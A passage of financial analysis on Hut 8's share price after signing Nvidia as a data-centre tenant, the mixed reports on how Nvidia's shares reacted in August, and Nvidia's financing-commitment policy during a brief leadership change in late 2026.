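Having Nvidia as the tenant did not keep Hut 8's shares from falling about 28% in six weeks, from slightly above $111 on 22 July to about $80 by 1 September. Palmer's $195 target was then 143% above the market price, which implies the $80 figure. Hut 8 published its second-quarter results during that period, and Palmer had warned that changes in the value of its bitcoin would make them "messy". The 4% rise after the Anthropic reports recovered only a small part of the loss. In December the shares rose 12% on the new lease, according to CoinLab's *Hut 8 signs 18-year, $7.2B AI data center lease* (2026), so investors still reward Hut 8 for signing customers.

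It is less clear how Nvidia's shares reacted in August. Peddie reports that they fell more than 2% on the results, but ends the same article by saying that they surged. Prices in late trading often reverse during an earnings call, which may explain both statements. Investors also had other news to weigh besides the commitments, including higher memory costs and Nvidia's first growth forecast for a full year ahead. Up to then the shares had gained only 12% in 2026, about a fifth as much as a leading index of chip companies. Peddie connects this weak performance with Huang's series of financing deals, which Peddie sees as an attempt to secure demand, but investors may have had other reasons to prefer different chip companies.

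### Nvidia's policy since November

Kress led Nvidia for only eleven days before the company reinstated Huang, who had resigned for reasons unrelated to the commitments. She promised to be selective in supporting customers but described the situation as "business as usual". Nvidia is not known to have cancelled any lease or guarantee during those days.

The period was too short to show whether she would have run the policy differently. The October figures for guarantees and neocloud commitments and the pause in the revenue-sharing scheme all reflect decisions made before Huang left.

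Huang is not known to have announced any change to the policy since his return. His remarks in August suggest he would prefer to do more of these deals, while Kress's in November suggest more caution. Nvidia's results for the January quarter, probably due in late February 2027, will include the first commitment figures since his return. S&P's 90 days end at about the same time.
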